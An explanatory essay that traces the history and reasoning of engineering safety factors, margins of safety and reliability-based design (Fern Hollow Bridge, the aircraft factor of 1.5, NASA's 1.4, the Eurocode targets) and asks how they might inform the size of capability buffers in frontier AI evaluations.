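# Engineering Safety Factors and Design Margins as Precedents for AI Capability Buffers

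## Loads, limits, margins and the growth of AI capability

Engineers design bridges, aircraft and reactors to withstand greater loads than they expect. They add this reserve, often called a safety factor, safety margin or design margin, because nobody can predict every load or see every flaw. Builders have added extra strength since antiquity, but explicit numerical factors date only from the 1860s, according to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*. Extra strength also has disadvantages, which Hansson illustrates with a thick-trunked tree that survives storms but loses the competition for light to taller, thinner neighbours.

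Before releasing a model, AI developers test it for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, and compare the results with a level at which they require stronger safeguards. A few months later the same model may be able to do more, because people have found better ways to use it, and its successor may be more capable still. A capability buffer is the gap a developer keeps between the test result that triggers action and the level of capability that worries the developer. The question here is how large that gap should be, and whether the methods engineers use to set safety margins can help developers choose it.

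### A bridge and its reserve

A load is a force on a structure. Bridge engineers separate the dead load, which is the weight of the bridge and everything permanently attached to it, from the live load, which is mostly traffic. Resistance is the largest load the structure can bear without failing. In the glossary that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) uses, a bridge has failed once cracking or bending stops it from doing its usual job, even if it has not collapsed.

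The Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh collapsed on 28 January 2022, when a steel plate in one of its legs gave way. The 447-foot bridge was carrying a bus and four cars when it fell about 100 feet into a park. Clogged drains had let water run down the legs, and rust had eaten away the steel at the bottom.

Engineers had calculated the bridge's load rating, which is how much traffic it could safely carry, and arrived at a limit of 26 tons. NTSB's *Maintenance and Oversight Failures Led to 2022 Pittsburgh Bridge Collapse* (2024) identified three errors in the calculation. The engineers accounted incorrectly for the missing steel, overstated the legs' ability to resist buckling, and assumed too thin a layer of asphalt. The construction magazine ENR reported in *NTSB Faults Maintenance, Inspection Oversight for Fern Hollow Bridge Collapse* that the asphalt was about twice its 3-inch design thickness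 and that a correct calculation would have cut the limit to 3 tons. NTSB concluded that the correct result would have required the city to close the bridge, so the safety margin implied by the 26-ton limit did not exist.

Reserve can be a ratio, a difference or a length of time. Take an imaginary bridge that can bear 60 tons of traffic and never meets more than 20. Its resistance is three times its load, and that ratio is a factor. It could take another 40 tons, and that difference is a margin. The two can diverge a good deal: a bridge that can bear 600 tons and meets 560 has the same 40-ton margin, but a factor of only 1.07. (Aerospace engineers use "margin of safety" more narrowly, for the strength left over after they have applied the required factor.)

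Even specialists use the word "margin" loosely. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Definition of Generalized Concepts of Safety Margins* (2005) calls safety margin "a fuzzy term" and separates two distances that are often both called margins: the distance from a plant's predicted behaviour to the regulator's limit, and the distance from that limit to the point where the equipment stops working. Similarly, a 25-ton truck on a sound bridge with a posted 26-ton limit is one ton below the limit but much further from causing a collapse.

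Time is the least obvious form of reserve. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) gives the example of a driver who stays three seconds behind the car in front. For a structure, the counterpart is the time until the next inspection. If rust took 2 tons of strength a year from the 60-ton bridge, its 40-ton margin would last 20 years, and inspections every two years would give plenty of warning. With a 3-ton margin, the bridge could fail before the next inspection. The time available therefore depends on how fast the margin shrinks as well as on its size.

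### Four reasons for keeping reserve

Hansson lists five things that safety factors compensate for: higher loads than foreseen, worse material than foreseen, imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. He classes the first two as variability and the others as genuine uncertainty. Testing more steel gives a more accurate estimate of how much its strength varies, but does not reduce the variation. Study can reduce uncertainty, but this does not always lead to a smaller safety factor. Clausen and Cantwell point out that toxicologists who learn more about how rats and humans differ may find that they need a larger factor than their customary 10.

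The other two reasons concern change over time. One is that demand grows, because owners ask more of a thing than its designers planned for. *Safety Margins and Design Margins* (2017), based on case studies of a truck and a jet-engine component, distinguishes safety margins, which cover uncertainty about use, from design margins, which cover changing requirements. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency warned that successive power increases and life extensions could erode a reactor's original margins while the plant still met every regulatory requirement. The other reason is that things lose strength through rust, wear and fatigue.

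Fern Hollow combined three of the four. The extra asphalt added load, rust removed strength, and the buckling calculation was simply wrong.

Engineers disagree about what a given safety factor covers, so a number borrowed from engineering is of little use unless that is specified. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen argue in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* that the aircraft factor of 1.5 covers loads above the expected maximum, the bending those loads cause, and parts that are slightly thin but within tolerance. They say it does not cover faulty analysis, poor design, manufacturing mistakes or variation in material strength, which engineers account for when they choose the strength values for their calculations. Hansson's list is much wider. The 2017 study describes the risk of covering an uncertainty more than once, when several teams each add a margin for it without knowing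 that the others have.

### How developers test for dangerous capabilities

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how developers assess frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Developers begin with threat modelling, which means working out how somebody could use a model's abilities to cause serious harm and what a given attacker would gain from it. They use this to choose capability thresholds, then design tests, called dangerous capability evaluations, to show when a model is approaching a threshold.

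The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It also tests them on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) state in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a risky activity, such as releasing a model, may go ahead if the model is below the threshold or adequate safety measures are in place. In principle they would prefer thresholds that refer directly to the likelihood and severity of harm, but they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for this. They therefore recommend using such estimates to help set capability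 thresholds and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common approach in developers' safety frameworks. Capability is a proxy for the actual danger, which also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are and how well prepared everyone else is.

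### Why a result can understate later ability

The measured ability of an AI model, unlike the strength of a steel beam, depends on how skilfully testers question it. Elicitation is the effort testers put into bringing out the most a model can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* states that evaluations can show when a model reaches a threshold only if elicitation is sufficient. The *autonomy evals guide* from METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems work unaided, includes advice on allowing for elicitation gaps and a list of checks that a result is meaningful. Some gaps have mundane causes. Worked examples, useful documents or an instruction to think step by step can all improve performance, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes, so a tester who leaves them out can get a lower score from the same model.

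Tools and scaffolding are a larger source of later gains. Scaffolding is software around a model that helps it break a big task into parts and hand some of them to copies of itself. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published results on such techniques and estimated how much training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to increasing training computation more than 5 times, and some to increasing it more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The multiples come from models of 2023 and earlier, so it would be unwise to apply them to current ones. The low cost matters more than the multiples, because it allows many people other than the developer to make these improvements. METR uses the engineering term "safety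 margin" for the allowance that evaluators should add for future enhancements, and has outlined research to inform it.

The best recent evidence concerns the computation a model uses while doing a task. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers usually cap the number a model may spend on a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the caps to between 10 and 1,000 times the usual level, summarised a model's earlier work so that it could continue past the limit of its memory, and let it submit answers repeatedly. They deliberately chose simple methods, so even their higher scores are not a ceiling. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises this work, reports that about 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more, and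 that no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. The effect varies by task, and on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

AISI also reports results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate (here 80%, on cyber tasks). One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. Suppose a developer had set its threshold at 2 hours. The model would appear to have a safety factor of 3 when tested with 2.5 million tokens, but the same model would be at twice the threshold with 50 million.

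Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, raises a harder problem of definition. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes calling further training elicitation when it makes a model's existing behaviours more reliable, and creation when it widens the range of behaviours the model can reach. The distinction is reasonable, and it matters for buffers because better testing can reduce the part of a buffer that covers hidden ability, but not the part that covers ability added later.

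### Growth of one model and growth across models

All of these gains can happen to a single released model, whose weights, the numbers that training produced, may stay the same while tools improve and computation gets cheaper. The developer sets the buffer once, at release, and it has to last until the next assessment or until the model goes out of use. A developer that has published the weights cannot take them back.

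A successor model has new weights, and the developer can test it afresh. For a successor, the reserve has to cover the time between assessments, so that a new model does not pass a threshold before anyone tests it again or before stronger safeguards are ready. To isolate the growth that comes from new models, McFadyen and colleagues compared three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, using the same software, prompts and token budgets. At large budgets, the newer models usually solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably.

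The two kinds of growth are distinct but not independent. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones, so an allowance based on last year's model is probably too small for this year's. A fixed set of tasks can also become too easy. By May 2026, two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were succeeding almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite, even with only 2.5 million tokens, so the suite could no longer measure the limits of their ability.

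### Two ways to map the engineering picture onto AI

One mapping treats the test result as the load, the capability threshold as the limit, and the distance between them as the buffer. Its advantage is that the result and the threshold can be in the same unit, such as hours of skilled work. Its weakness is that people choose the threshold, so it need not mark the point where harm begins. In the nuclear agency's terms, the buffer is separate from the distance between the limit and actual harm, which nobody has measured well.

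The other mapping treats capability as the load and safeguards as the resistance. Safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and restricting who has access. Failure means that the safeguards don't prevent harm. This mapping is closer to a real bridge, and it matches the second half of Koessler and colleagues' rule, which lets a model above the threshold go ahead if it has adequate protection. But the load and the resistance have no common unit, so nobody can yet divide one by the other to get a safety factor.

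The four reasons for reserve look different in each mapping:

| Reason for reserve | Capability against a threshold | Capability against safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Natural variation | Scores differ between runs of the same test | Attackers differ in skill and persistence |
| Ignorance | Testers fail to bring out what the model can do | Safeguards have weaknesses that nobody has found |
| Growth in demand | Tools, computation and fine-tuning raise ability | The same gains make a successful attack more harmful |
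| Loss of strength | No direct counterpart, unless the threshold has to come down | People discover ways round the safeguards and share them |

The sections on AI below use the threshold mapping by default, because a capability buffer is by definition a distance to a threshold. The safeguard mapping applies where a model has already crossed a threshold and safety depends on whether the protections hold.

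## The factor of safety in structures and aircraft

Victorian engineers found the stress, or force per unit of area, at which iron, timber or stone broke, divided it by a factor of safety, and sized each part so that its stress never exceeded the result. William Rankine, who taught engineering at Glasgow, helped spread the practice through his textbooks. For a long time, building codes included the factor as a single number built into the permitted stresses. *A history of the safety factors* (2011) points out how strange it now looks to calculate loads and stresses to 0.01% and then add a margin of 50 to 100%.

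Extra iron makes a bridge more expensive, but extra weight can stop an aeroplane from flying. The first aviators still used large safety margins. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a US Air Force history, quotes a 1900 letter from Wilbur Wright to his father, saying that he was building his machine to carry about five times his own weight and testing every piece.

Designers in the 1920s expressed loads in g, as multiples of the aircraft's weight. In a 6g pull-out from a dive, the wings carry six times what they carry in level flight. Each type of aircraft had to withstand a single specified g without breaking. Engineers assumed that this was about twice what the aircraft would meet in the air, so the nominal factor for that decade was 2.0. But they were comparing it with typical manoeuvres, and no rule required pilots to stay below half the design load. In 1924 James Doolittle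 pulled up sharply at 162.5 mph in an Air Corps fighter designed for 8.5g and recorded 7.8g, so the true factor on that flight was 1.09. Muller and Schmid conclude that the figure of 2.0 was more of an opinion, based on limited data.

### Where 1.5 came from

After these flights, the design requirement for American fighters rose to 12g. *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements* (Ebner, 1957) gives the closest thing to a derivation of the 1.5 factor of safety. The flights had reached about 8g, and 12 divided by 8 is 1.5. But another fighter reached 9g in tests in 1930, and a 12g design would have had a factor of only 1.33 at that load.

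The US Air Corps adopted a factor of safety of 1.5 in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a general design requirement in March 1934. Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, state that nobody could support the number statistically at the time. Engineers had noticed that aircraft with an inferred factor of about 1.5 were flying safely. Muller and Schmid call it a compromise opinion based on flight operations, and Zipay and colleagues compare it to the rules of baseball, which also have no single origin. US airworthiness regulations (14 CFR 25.303) now require a factor of 1.5 on limit loads unless another rule specifies otherwise.

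Other countries used higher factors. Britain kept 2.0 until 1936, and Germany used 1.8 until 1945. This did not necessarily make their aircraft stronger, because they also chose different limit loads. Ebner compared the American and German rules for very heavy aircraft. The American rules multiplied a limit load of 2.5g by 1.5, giving 3.75g, while the German rules multiplied 2.0g by 1.8, giving 3.6g, so the American rules required a stronger aircraft despite their lower factor. You therefore learn little from a factor of safety unless you know how the engineers chose the load it multiplies.

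A popular story traces the factor of 1.5 to the properties of aluminium. Metal loaded below its yield strength springs back when the load is removed. Past its yield strength it stays bent, and at its ultimate strength it breaks. If an alloy's ultimate strength is 1.5 times its yield strength, an aircraft that doesn't bend permanently at limit load will automatically hold 1.5 times that load. Raju, Stadler and colleagues (2012) repeat the story in *White Paper on Factors of Safety*, a NASA review. They write that by 1932 there was evidence that parts of successful aircraft were not yielding, and that everyone accepted 1.5 as the factor because the usual alloy, 17ST, had that ratio of ultimate to yield strength.

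The Air Corps had already adopted 1.5 for tails by then, and the ratio looks wrong too. Zipay and colleagues reproduce strengths from a 1940 handbook of aircraft materials, some of which are below (in pounds per square inch):

| Material | Ultimate strength | Yield strength | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17ST aluminium sheet | 55,000 | 32,000 | 1.72 |
| 24ST aluminium sheet | 62,000 | 40,000 | 1.55 |
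| 1025 steel | 55,000 | 36,000 | 1.53 |
| X-4130 steel, thin plate and tube | 95,000 | 75,000 | 1.27 |
| Spruce in compression | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1.25 |

Some common materials did break at about 1.5 times their yield stress. Muller and Schmid accept that this supported the decision but say it did not influence the choice, which seems the fairest conclusion. Ebner's figures show that by the 1950s high-strength materials were breaking at only 1.1 to 1.25 times their yield stress, and the aircraft factor was still 1.5.

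### From limit load to margin of safety

The terms "limit" and "ultimate" date from 1936, when an Air Corps engineer named Epstein proposed them to replace "applied" and "design", which people kept confusing. Limit load is the largest load that engineers expect on a part. For aircraft, Larsen and Raju explain in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, this is the largest load in the lifetime of the whole fleet, so a single aircraft among thousands can set it. At limit load, the part must not bend permanently in any way that matters. Ultimate load is limit load times the factor of safety, and there the part may bend permanently but must not break.

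Take a wing fitting with a limit load of 100 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of a 10-tonne lorry. A factor of 1.5 makes the ultimate load 150 kN. Suppose that tests and calculations show the fitting can be relied on to hold 165 kN, which engineers call its allowable load. The margin of safety is what remains after the factor:

margin of safety = allowable load ÷ (limit load × factor of safety) − 1

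The fitting's margin is 165 ÷ 150 − 1, or +0.10. A part with a margin of zero passes because it has exactly the strength the rules require. If the allowable load were 140 kN, the margin would be −0.07 and the fitting would fail its check, even though it could carry 40% more than the highest load it was expected to meet.

The margin also shows how much the load can grow. If the aircraft gets heavier and the limit load rises to 110 kN, the ultimate load becomes 165 kN and the margin falls to zero. If the load grew further, engineers would have to strengthen the fitting or restrict how pilots fly the aircraft. Engineers repeat the calculation for each way the part could fail, such as tearing or buckling, and report the lowest margin.

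Definitions differ between industries. Raju and colleagues point out that many mechanical engineering textbooks divide the allowable load directly by the limit load. By that definition, the same fitting has a factor of safety of 1.65 and a margin of 0.65.

The loads and strengths in the formula are usually conservative already. For crewed spacecraft, engineers often set the limit load at a level that 99.87% of simulated launches stay below. They take the allowable load from the low end of the material's test results. Early in a project, they may also multiply the predicted loads by an uncertainty factor, which shrinks as the design settles. Larsen and Raju set its minimum at 1.5 for the first round of calculations. At that value, a first estimate of 100 kN would become 150 kN, and a factor of safety of 1.4 would then raise it to 210 kN. Zipay and colleagues want engineers to stop using these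 uncertainty factors as a general practice, because weight is much harder to remove from a structure than to add. Removing excess weight cost $10,000 a pound on Apollo and $50,000 a pound on the Space Shuttle.

### What the factor covers

Zipay and colleagues allow the factor of safety to cover only loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are thin but within tolerance.

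Loads above the limit do occur. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in a gust considerably stronger than its design limit. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, and the people inside experienced up to 5g, but the crew recovered control. American rules in the 1950s set the limit for heavy transports at 2.5g. If a similar limit applied to the 747, the factor of 1.5 would account for only 3.75g, so the aircraft must have been stronger than required or met its peak load under conditions that were easier on the structure.

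Thickness is on the list because a large spacecraft has tens of thousands of parts, and analysts cannot use the exact thickness of each one. For parts where strength was critical, the Shuttle rules let them assume up to 1.10 times the minimum thickness on the drawing. A part made at the minimum could then be about 9% thinner than the calculation assumed. If its strength is proportional to its thickness, its factor of safety would be about 1.27 instead of the required 1.4. The International Space Station's rules were stricter and required analysts to use the minimum thickness for pressure vessels and for parts that had no backup, because the station would stay in orbit for more than 15 years with no chance to inspect or repair its structure.

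The factor of safety is not meant to cover material variation, because the allowable load already accounts for it. It is also not meant to cover analysis errors, poor design or manufacturing mistakes, because competent work and quality control are supposed to prevent them. The NASA engineers regard it as luck if the factor saves an aircraft with a badly drilled hole.

Raju and colleagues, also writing for NASA, take almost the opposite view. They say the factor covers uncertainty in analysis, material properties and manufacturing, but is not meant to cover uncertainty about external loads. Modlin and Zipay responded that the white paper contained errors and misinterpretations of the factor's history. Ebner had earlier given the broadest list, which included errors in loads, stresses, materials and dimensions. Sandauer (2017), in *A new look at the problem of safety factor in glider design*,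 thinks it unreasonable to use one number to guard against both high loads and low strength, and proposes a separate provision for high loads.

Zipay and colleagues have the better case on the history. The factor grew out of measurements of loads in flight, and the regulation applies it to external loads. But a wing that is 50% stronger than necessary will survive a moderate error in the stress calculation just as well as a moderate gust. The disagreement is about what engineers may count on the factor to cover. Suppose the true stress in a part is 1.2 times the calculated stress. The part will probably survive, but its factor against a severe gust has fallen from 1.5 to 1.25 without anyone knowing. Designers who rely on the full 1.5 for gusts therefore can't also count on it to cover errors in the stress calculation.

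Larsen has written on both sides of this divide, with Zipay and with Raju. Larsen and Raju advise analysts to keep some minimum *margin* of safety, on top of the factor, to cover variation between parts and the limits of the analysis. This is a sensible solution because it leaves the factor for overloads and covers the other uncertainties with a separate, visible reserve.

### The "no-test" factor of 2.0

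Engineers normally confirm these calculations by loading a real structure. Testing every part of a spacecraft is often impractical, so engineers got into the habit of using a factor of 2.0 for untested metal parts.

Zipay and colleagues tried to find out where the factor of 2.0 for untested structures came from. Early in the Shuttle programme, some Air Force payloads that had passed tests to ultimate load needed modifications before they could fly. NASA agreed to accept the modifications on analysis alone if they had a factor of 2.0. Several other projects used 2.0 for untested parts, including the metal components of the Hubble Space Telescope, though Skylab's launch shroud used 3.0. Engineers in the payload programmes copied 2.0 from one project to the next until it became a rule in practice, and some began to cite it as a reason not to test main structures.

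The factor of 2.0 stayed in use after its original justification no longer applied. The original payloads had passed their tests, and the factor covered only the changes to them. It gives much less assurance for an entirely untested structure. If the analyst has misunderstood how the load travels through a frame, one strut may carry three times its predicted load, and doubling its strength will not prevent it from failing. The requirements for NASA's Constellation programme stated that there was no such thing as an "analysis-only" factor and that engineers had to decide case by case.

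Raju and colleagues were more open to setting a numerical factor for untested hardware. They noted that NASA's Goddard centre recommended 2.6, and they wanted the agency's standard to suggest a value. The next revision, NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2014), gives no such value for metal structures. Under this revision, projects that skip testing should use larger factors, but a larger factor does not by itself justify skipping the test. Projects also need other grounds, such as a simple structure with obvious load paths or a close resemblance to one that has already passed.

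### Why spacecraft use 1.4

NASA's minimum factor of safety for metal spacecraft structures is 1.4. Zipay and colleagues trace it to the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a crewed spaceplane for which the Air Force studied whether 1.5 was suitable for large boosters that separate in flight. To save weight, the engineers let operating stresses come closer to the yield point. They were unsure how big pressurised tanks would behave under flight loads and heat, so they used a factor of 1.1 against yielding alongside the 1.4 against breaking.

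They meant the pair of factors for that booster only. NASA programmes later accepted the 1.4 ultimate factor with a yield factor of 1.0, which removed the original margin against yielding.

NASA put other protections in its place. On launch day, engineers updated the flight software to keep loads down during ascent. Flight rules restricted loads during the return, and instruments on the vehicle let engineers check their models against real flights. Raju and colleagues describe a 1999 case in which a calculation showed a negative margin in the tail of the shuttle Columbia. Mission planners changed the ascent path to avoid the critical load and accepted a slightly lower chance of launching on a given day. Flights under this restriction provided better data on the loads, and NASA eventually lifted the restriction.

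Controls of this kind don't remove the need for a factor of safety. On the first Shuttle flight, the pressure wave from booster ignition had a higher frequency than engineers expected and shook the vehicle at one of its natural frequencies. Engineers found a buckled strut afterwards and used water to damp the wave on later flights.

In the early 1990s NASA asked structural engineers from across the agency to agree on common minimum factors, because its centres were using different ones. The group, which included people from crewed and robotic programmes, settled on 1.4 for both. They thought a lower factor would not save enough weight to be worth the risk. The resulting standard, first issued in 1996, is based on their consensus judgement.

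### Does better analysis justify a lower factor?

Lowering an aircraft's factor of safety saves less weight than one might expect. In a set of aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, structural weight was roughly proportional to the factor of safety raised to the power 0.604. Zipay and colleagues use this formula to calculate that lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 saves about 4% of the structural weight, and lowering it to 1.25 saves about 10.5%. The formula is old and applies only to some materials, so these figures are a rough guide for a modern aircraft. They also leave out the drawbacks of a lower factor. More of the rare overloads will break the structure, more of the structures that survive will need repairs, and higher everyday stresses will shorten their life.

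By the 1970s engineers could predict loads and stresses far better than in 1934. *Factors of Safety*, a collection of three papers for NATO's aeronautical advisory group, reports that this progress and the "lack of a rational basis" for the factors had started a debate about changing them. *Ultimate Factor for Structural Design of Modern Fighters* (Sensburg, Bartsch and Bergmann, 1987) argues that the factor is needed as much as before, because better methods also let designers find and remove strength that crude methods used to leave in by accident, which brings the finished aircraft closer to its calculated limits.

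Sensburg and colleagues did not think anyone could settle this, least of all with a certification agency, so they proposed limiting the loads. A modern fighter is often unstable and can fly only while its flight computers work. The same computers can block any manoeuvre that would exceed limit load. If they fail, the aircraft is lost anyway, so relying on them to prevent overloads as well adds little risk. The computers cannot limit landing or gust loads, so designers would keep the factor of 1.5 for landings, and for gusts unless the aircraft had a system to reduce gust loads.

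Engineers used a different method to get a lower factor for the Shuttle's External Tank, which held its main propellants. They applied 1.25 to the highly predictable part of the load, such as weight and steady thrust, and 1.4 to the rest. If 80% of the load was predictable, the combined factor was 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 1.4, or 1.28. They could use the formula only during ascent and where at least 75% of the load was predictable. According to Larsen and Raju, the formula helped save 6,000 pounds of weight. They would like aerospace engineers to go further and apply separate factors to loads and strengths, chosen to meet a target reliability, as civil engineers already do.

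Raju and colleagues accept the tank as a special case because NASA had extensive flight experience, test results and manufacturing data for it. They are much more critical of projects that asked for a lower factor because their "loads were well known". They argue that well-known loads were already a condition for lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4, so they can't also justify going below 1.4.

Much of this debate depends on what the factor is for. If it covers errors in analysis, better analysis is a reason to reduce it. But better stress calculations don't justify reducing a factor that covers overloads in flight, which requires better knowledge or control of the loads. The fighter and the fuel tank are therefore stronger cases for reducing the factor than a general appeal to modern computers, because both involve something specific about the loads.

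### The conditions a factor of safety needs

A factor of safety multiplies any error in the limit load along with the load itself. If the true maximum load on the 100 kN fitting is 170 kN, a design with a factor of 1.5 and an allowable load of 165 kN can break in normal service. In the blog post *Factors of Safety*, NASA manager Hale (2008) describes a credible answer about the maximum load as a vital step at the start of design. NASA allows its factors to be used only when limit loads are well defined. Those of early 1920s fighters were not, so their nominal factor of 2.0 could fall to 1.09 in a single pull-up.

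Engineers also need to know how a part will fail, because they calculate each margin against a particular kind of failure. For example, NASA's factor is 1.4 for metal, but 2.0 for safety-critical composite parts around joints and changes in thickness, where stresses are hard to calculate. Glass in robotic spacecraft needs 3.0 even with testing, since it always contains flaws and moisture can help cracks grow.

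The value of the factor comes from service experience, so its reliability depends on how closely the new structure resembles the old ones. Raju and colleagues warn that engineers cannot apply a factor based on historical data to cases outside that history without new evidence. They also want NASA to recalculate the strength of long-lived vehicles periodically, because corrosion, wear and damage during maintenance can weaken a structure while its paperwork still shows the original factor.

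## Reliability targets and partial safety factors

A factor of safety compares one load with one strength. Real loads and strengths vary, so two structures with the same factor can have very different chances of failing.

*Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*, a 1980 US National Bureau of Standards study by Bruce Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell, examined how to set safety levels in building codes. It compared two concrete roofs with the same snow load and permitted stresses, one a heavy slab on beams and the other a light folded plate. The heavy roof is less likely to fail because most of its load is its own weight, which engineers can calculate much more precisely than they can predict snow.

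A single safety factor can mislead more seriously when one load offsets another. Ellingwood's group described a structure whose weight compresses its base by 400 pounds per square inch (psi), while the design wind stretches one side by 500 psi. The net tension is 100 psi. If the material can take 200 psi, the structure appears to have a safety factor of 2. But if the wind stress rises by only 20%, to 600 psi, the net tension reaches 200 psi, the most the material can take. The group mentions this as a suggested cause of the collapse of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England.

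### The reliability index

The reliability index measures the gap between load and resistance relative to how much they vary. Suppose that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and vary independently of each other. The index, usually written β, is

β = (mean resistance − mean load) ÷ √(σ_R² + σ_Q²)

where σ_R and σ_Q are the standard deviations of resistance and load. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between them. The structure fails when the load exceeds the resistance, so β is the number of standard deviations between the average case and failure. The probability of failure is

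P = Φ(−β)

where Φ(−β) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean. Here are two imaginary structures:

| | Structure A | Structure B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean resistance | 150 | 150 |
| Mean load | 100 | 100 |
| Ratio of means | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation of resistance | 15 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of load | 20 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | 25 | 12.5 |
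| Reliability index | 2 | 4 |
| Probability of failure | 2.3% | 0.003% |

Structure A is about 700 times as likely to fail as structure B, although the ratio of strength to load is 1.5 in both. To give both a reliability index of 3.8, an engineer would have to raise A's mean resistance to about 210 and could lower B's to about 147, assuming the scatter in strength stays the same percentage of the mean. The same level of safety therefore requires a factor of 2.1 for A and 1.47 for B.

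### Splitting the factor

Cornell proposed in 1969 that building codes use an index of this kind. It was practical because it required only means and standard deviations, and engineers seldom had enough data to establish a full distribution.

The early version's value depended on how the engineer wrote the condition for failure. "Resistance minus load is below zero" and "the logarithm of resistance divided by load is below zero" describe the same event, but the approximation engineers used at the time gives structure A an index of 2.0 with the first wording and 1.8 with the second. Hasofer and Lind fixed this flaw in 1974. They measured load and resistance in standard deviations from their means, drew the boundary where load equals resistance, and defined the index as the shortest distance from the average case to that boundary. Rewriting the equation doesn't move the boundary, so it doesn't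 change the index.

The nearest point on the boundary is also the most likely combination of load and resistance at which the structure fails. For structure A, this is where both equal 132, with the load 1.6 standard deviations above its mean and the resistance 1.2 below its mean. An engineer can therefore achieve an index of 2 by multiplying the mean load by a partial factor of 1.32 and the mean resistance by a partial factor of 0.88, then requiring the reduced resistance to be at least as large as the increased load. Dividing 1.32 by 0.88 gives the original factor of 1.5. The load has the larger adjustment because it is more variable.

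American engineers call the resulting method load and resistance factor design. Each load has its own factor, usually above 1, and the resistance has a factor below 1:

resistance factor × nominal resistance ≥ sum of (load factor × nominal load)

The nominal values are the ones the code specifies for design, which may differ from the means. Designers don't have to calculate a probability, because the committee that writes the code did so when it chose the factors.

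### Calibration to existing practice

The committee needs a target index before it can choose factors. Ellingwood's group took theirs from existing buildings, a procedure called calibration. They started with beams, columns, walls and other common parts that met the 1979 codes, in materials including steel, concrete, masonry and timber. They then calculated the index of each part, using the same method and their best estimates of how loads and strengths vary.

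Average practice corresponded to an index of about 3.0 for dead load combined with live load or snow, 2.5 for combinations with wind, and 1.75 for combinations with earthquakes. They then looked for a single set of load factors that would roughly reproduce these levels in every material. For dead load D and live load L the result was

1.2D + 1.6L

A floor that carries 80 kN of dead load and 20 kN of live load has a factored load of 1.2 × 80 + 1.6 × 20 = 128 kN, so the average factor is 1.28. If the proportions are reversed, the factored load is 152 kN and the average factor is 1.52. The floor with more live load needs to be stronger because more of its load is unpredictable. NASA applied the same reasoning to the Shuttle's External Tank.

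For loads that offset each other, the group proposed multiplying the dead load by only 0.9 and the wind by 1.3. In the earlier example, the dead load would then contribute 360 psi of compression and the wind 650 psi of tension. The net tension of 290 psi would exceed the 200 psi the material can take, so a design that passed the old check would fail the new one.

The group left resistance factors to the committees responsible for each material. A steel committee could choose a different target from a timber committee, but a designer using both materials in one building would need only one set of load factors.

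Calibration preserves roughly the average level of safety that people already accept and makes it more even, but it can't show whether that level was right. Taken literally, a reliability index of 1.75 means a failure probability of 4%, against 0.13% for an index of 3.0. Ellingwood's group suggested that engineers could deal with the discrepancy by showing that their simplified wind and earthquake calculations were conservative, showing that buildings were stronger than necessary against ordinary loads, explaining why a lower level of safety was acceptable for wind and earthquakes, or raising that level. The group kept the existing levels and left the question for the profession to debate.

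### The European target of 3.8

EN 1990 sets out the approach to safety in the Eurocodes, the structural design standards shared by European countries. Formichi (2025), in *EN 1990 'Eurocode: Basis of structural and geotechnical design'*, describes a reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years as the "central" reference value, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000 over that period. National authorities are responsible for the actual target.

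A reliability index is only meaningful together with its time period. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an expert group that publishes a model code for probabilistic design, recommends an index of 4.2 over one year for ordinary offices and apartment buildings. JCSS's *Target Reliability* equates this with a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000 a year. If failures in different years were independent, the probability over 50 years would be about 1 in 2,000, or an index of 3.3, which is less demanding than the European 50-year target of 3.8.

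The JCSS targets also depend on the cost of extra safety. They range from 3.1, where failure would do little harm and extra safety is expensive, to 4.7, where failure would be serious and extra safety is cheap. JCSS usually recommends a lower target for existing structures, because strengthening a finished building costs more than strengthening its design before construction.

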